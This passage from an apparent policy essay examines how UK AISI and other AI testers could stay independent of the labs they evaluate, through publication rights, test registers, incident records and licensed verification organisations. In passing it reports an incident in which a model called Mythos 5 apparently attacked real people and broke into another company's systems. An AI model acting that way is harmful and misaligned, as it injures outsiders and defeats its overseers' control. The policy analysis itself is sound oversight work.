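Labs might respond to a publication right by submitting fewer models or giving testers less to look at. A public register of every test AISI requested, with the lab's answer, would discourage outright refusals. In the earlier invented example, 68% of the withheld models were flawed, so once a register showed which models were withheld, a lab with a sound model would have a strong reason to submit it. Each sound model submitted would make the remaining withheld models more suspect, and if every sound model were submitted, readers could conclude that all the withheld ones were flawed.

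Real registers would be less conclusive, because labs also refuse tests for other reasons. The register should therefore record the lab's stated reason, including whether a foreign government had asked it to refuse. In September 2026, readers would have learned from such an entry that the missing tests reflected American policy more than the quality of the models. Keeping a register would cost almost nothing, but it would embarrass labs and ministers who would rather not give regular updates.

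Some findings are too dangerous ever to publish. AISI could report those to a small group of MPs, as British intelligence agencies already do with the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material. An annual report could give Parliament the number of serious findings, the number AISI had published, and the number the labs had fixed. MPs could then ask about problems they would not otherwise have suspected. This would work only if AISI's superiors let it answer frankly and AISI found time to meet the committee.

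### Work that needs no consent

A tester can also become less dependent by doing more work that it can do without anyone's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has much to offer beyond early tests, and they want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that check AI systems for their customers. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other national institutes and independent evaluators use. With steady funding, Inspect could become the standard tool and make it cheaper to start an assurance company.

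AISI could also help set requirements for companies that check AI in power stations and other critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation service could certify the companies that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research with ARIA on how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think AISI could act as a neutral intermediary because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They accept that supporting an industry would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against spreading its technical staff across too much work.

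Having other work available would reduce the loss a tester risks by publishing a harsh report. In the earlier example, a tester with one supplier stood to lose 1.0, so it held back a report worth 0.6. If staff who lost access could move to other work worth half as much, the expected loss would fall to 0.5, and the tester would publish. This helps only if the same people can do the other work well, and an expert at breaking safeguards may not be much use in accreditation.

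Testers don't need a lab's consent to test downloadable models, but those models lag behind the frontier. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in two Chinese models, and the length of hacking tasks that models can handle was doubling every five months. A tester confined to those models would therefore have been testing systems that could handle tasks only about 40% to 60% as long as the frontier models could.

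Models that labs sell but keep on their own servers are more up to date, and anyone can test them after launch. But a tester that attacks a safeguard too hard may lose its account, unless the lab suspends its bans, as OpenAI did for AISI. The lab could also object that the attack breaches its terms of use. A law protecting government testers from account bans would be much narrower than a right of access to unreleased models, and ministers might find it easier to pass.

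AISI depends only partly on labs when it investigates incidents. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim holds part of the evidence and can share it with AISI. But only the lab has the full record of the model's reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues needed to explain why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. Requiring labs to hand over records after a serious incident would give AISI the missing evidence. Labs would find this requirement harder to oppose because it would affect them only after something had gone wrong.

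### Independent verification organisations

Some reformers would rather have licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, do the testing. Kalkar and colleagues describe what such a system would need to stay independent. Most of them work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they have some stake in the field's growth, but their proposals would restrict evaluators as well as labs.

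Kalkar and colleagues' first proposal would change how evaluators are chosen and paid. Labs often choose and pay their own evaluators, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Under the proposal, labs would have to pay into a fund whose administrator would choose the evaluator for each job. A lab could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but couldn't pick a friendlier one. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. This is close to what worked in Gujarat, except that a committee would assign the work by rotation or competition instead of at random.

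Access would follow a plan the evaluator writes before testing. An oversight body would check that the evaluator's requests were proportionate. If the lab refused a request, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a final, binding decision. If evidence was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a proper finding, so that a lab can't get a better result by hiding evidence.

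AISI could adopt that last rule now. When it was unable to check the launch version of GPT-5.5 properly, it could have published a formal finding of "insufficient evidence" on the final safeguards. OpenAI would then have had a reason to give AISI more time with the next model.

Other rules address evaluators' financial ties to labs and labs' use of evaluations to gain legitimacy. Evaluators wouldn't assess a lab if they or their close family owned shares in it, and they couldn't sell advice to the companies they examine. Each finding would apply only to the version and use they tested, so a lab couldn't present a test of one model as approval of the whole company.

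Kalkar and colleagues warn that the present system is open to capture by industry and by ideology, because it relies on the labs' goodwill and the bodies that should supervise it barely exist. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff. The two groups move in the same social circles and share similar ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding evaluators inside labs will make it seem normal for labs to set the terms. Their own design would not enlarge the pool of experts, so the first licensed evaluators would probably include many of the people who do this work now.

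Existing laws contain only parts of the design. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly audit by auditors financially independent of them. California will let evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use them. In Congress, a draft bill of June 2026 would have CAISI license the evaluators of frontier models. That would conflict with one of the paper's main conditions, that the body overseeing evaluators should not conduct evaluations itself. CAISI tests frontier models, so it would be judging the work of organisations that examine the same models. It would also answer to an administration with its own interest in the results.

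The evaluations themselves need not be expensive. If five labs equally split a cost as large as AISI's entire budget of £66 million a year, each would pay £13.2 million a year. Building the institutions would be harder. The full design needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitrator and bodies to certify individual evaluators, and labs could try to influence each of them. The design also needs a law requiring labs to take part, and a government that can't pass a law on access will struggle to pass this one.

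### Which remedy addresses which problem

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each remedy would help if a government carried it out properly. It includes the rules on cooling-off periods, recusal and disclosure because the other remedies do little about staff who hope to join a lab.

| Remedy | Loss of access | Control of publication | Staff ties | Borrowed legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
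| Statutory access on the EU model | Helps a lot, unless Washington forbids it | Helps little: experts must keep secrets | Helps a little: checks on outside experts | May worsen it, if people take a legal test for approval |
| American pressure on labs | Helps CAISI, harms AISI | Moves control to the White House | No effect | May worsen it: labs gain from being "trusted partners" |
| Right to publish, with a public register | Mixed: refusals become visible, but labs may share less | Helps a lot | Helps a little: staff have less say over silence | Helps a lot, if reports state their limits |
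| Work that needs no consent | Makes the loss less costly | Helps a lot, for that work only | No effect | Helps a little: labs get no credit for volunteering |
| Verification organisations with a compulsory fund | Helps a lot, if labs must take part | Helps: each test produces a public statement | Helps a little: the same small pool of experts | Helps: findings cover one version and use |
| Cooling-off periods, recusal and disclosure | No effect | No effect | Helps, but may deter recruits | No effect |
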